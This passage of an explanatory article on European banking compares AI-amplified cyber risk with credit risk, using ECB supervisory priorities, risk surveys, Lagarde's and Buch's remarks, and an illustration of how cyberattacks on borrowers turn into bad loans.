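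Liquid assets, which banks can quickly turn into cash, don't solve the problem either. In the first quarter, euro area banks held enough of them to cover 153.93% of the money that would flow out during a 30-day crisis, a measure called the liquidity coverage ratio. But a bank needs working systems to sell those assets, receive the cash and send it on. The money helps later, when the bank compensates customers and pays for new equipment.

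An extra percentage point of capital can help a bank facing a recession more than one whose backups don't work, so a supervisor who treated cyber risk as a smaller version of credit risk would ask for the wrong remedy.

### What people worry about

Surveys give the claim its best support, but they ask different questions, and the wording decides what the answers can show.

Far more respondents named cyber risk than credit risk in both the EY and IIF survey of chief risk officers and the American poll that ABA Banking Journal reported. Neither survey measured how much respondents expected to lose from each risk.

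The European Banking Authority's questionnaire for banks can't show whether AI-driven cyber risk is now larger than credit risk, because it ranks cyber risk only among the drivers of operational risk. The figures Funcas reported in January have the same limitation.

The Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey focuses more on worst cases. It asks executives at UK banks, insurers and other financial firms which risks would have the greatest impact on the UK financial system if they materialised, and cyberattacks have been among the most common answers for years. Executives can give that answer even if they think a successful attack is very unlikely. The question also concerns the whole system, so we can't infer from the answers what executives fear most for their own firms.

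People can reasonably worry most about a risk that isn't the largest if more attention to it would make more difference. Fear of blame probably adds to the worry, since a breach makes one bank look careless, whereas a recession hurts every lender.

### How the ECB ranks the two

The ECB does not publish a ranking of risks by size. The closest thing is its supervisory priorities, which show where supervisors intend to focus their effort. The first priority in the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) is resilience to geopolitical risks and macro-financial uncertainty, which include much of what drives credit losses. The second is operational resilience and technology.

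The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) followed on 19 November, more than four months after Buch's letter. The title of the ECB's press release gave their focus as banks' "financial and operational resilience", so the first priorities since Mythos still put financial strength alongside working systems. If supervisors believed that cyber risk had replaced credit risk, the priorities would have been the natural place to announce it.

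The ECB's 2026 instructions to banks also suggest that credit risk is the larger concern, since far more of the new measures addressed credit risk than operational risk. Trend reported that the main targets included how banks handle non-performing exposures and how they collect and report risk data. Operational risk's share may be low because older work is unfinished, but the ECB is still concerned about loans.

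Buch discussed both risks in the ECB overview she prepared for finance ministers on 9 November, but did not compare them. She called asset quality "broadly stable", then listed reasons it could get worse. Corporate insolvencies were rising, financing had become more expensive, and companies exposed to high energy prices and fragile supply chains were under pressure. She said supervisors were closely watching credit quality and banks' lending standards. Her warning about frontier AI models came later, in a part about digitalisation.

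Her overview also presents AI as a source of credit risk. Companies in the AI industry are borrowing more, and trouble there or in private credit could eventually spread to banks. Banks' direct exposure is small so far. The ECB estimated AI-related lending at about €62 billion in the second quarter, or 1.2% of euro area banks' committed corporate exposures, though this excludes indirect lending and some data centres.

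Lagarde came much closer to the August headline on 20 November, when she told bankers in Frankfurt that the greatest immediate challenge for finance "may be" cyber threats made stronger by increasingly sophisticated AI agents. Balazs Koranyi covered her remarks for Reuters, and Folha de S.Paulo ran his report in Portuguese as *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *ECB's Lagarde* (2026) also has "may be" in English, but EconoTimes left it out and reported that these threats are her biggest immediate concern.

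The stronger version is defensible, because Lagarde also called AI combined with cyber threats the worry "that keeps me awake". But the word "immediate" matters, because attackers could strike tonight, while a wave of insolvencies takes months to reach the banks. Someone can therefore consider cyber risk the most immediate danger and still expect bad loans to cost more. According to Folha de S.Paulo, she also complained that policymakers had not paid enough attention to the threat, which would give her a good reason to put it strongly.

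She described the attackers as anonymous, hard to trace and often funded by "toxic states" with an interest in disruption. Her concern is sabotage more than theft, which fits the argument that cyber risk is the faster danger and perhaps has the worse worst case, though the loss figures are still missing.

### When a cyberattack becomes a bad loan

One of the two risks can cause the other, and ranking them against each other hides this. Buch touched on this link in July when she mentioned banks' lending policies.

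The simplest way a cyberattack can cause a credit loss is by stopping a borrower from operating. A manufacturer whose ordering system is down still has to pay wages, rent and interest. If its cash runs out before its systems are back, it misses loan payments, and its bank takes a credit loss even though nobody attacked the bank.

A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the British carmaker's production for about five weeks in autumn 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a UK body that assesses the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were suppliers that had temporarily lost their main customer. The UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker to steady its supply chain, so taxpayers took on part of the risk that lenders would otherwise have carried alone.

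For a bank, the worst case is an attack that hits many borrowers at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has lent €10 billion to small companies, and attackers disable an accounting program that a tenth of them use. Those companies can't send invoices for a month, and one in ten of them defaults, leaving €100 million of bad loans. If the bank recovers 60% of that, it loses €40 million, nearly as much as the €50 million it would normally lose on this portfolio in a year at a cost of risk of 0.5%.

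Small companies are the most likely weak point. They were already weaker borrowers. According to the ECB, 4.66% of loans to small and medium-sized firms were non-performing in the first quarter, compared with 3.44% for companies as a whole. Many small companies have no full-time security staff, and cheap AI tools make it worthwhile to attack firms that were once too small to target.

A bank could ask borrowers whether they keep offline backups and how long they could survive without their systems, much as it asks whether a factory has fire insurance. It could charge more if the answers were poor. Loan officers aren't security experts, though, and a small company can give all the right answers and still have a backup that fails. If banks refused to lend to firms with weak defences, those firms would have even less money to improve them.

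Cyberattacks can also lead to credit losses through fraud. Elderson described a case in which criminals borrowed in the names of invented customers. A bank may count the money lost in such a case as a credit loss, depending on how it classifies the fraud. Its credit statistics may also include loans to companies that attackers have put out of business. Some of the losses that make credit risk look so much larger could therefore begin with a cyberattack. The more AI helps attackers, the less a bank will be able to tell from its bad-loan figures alone what caused the losses.
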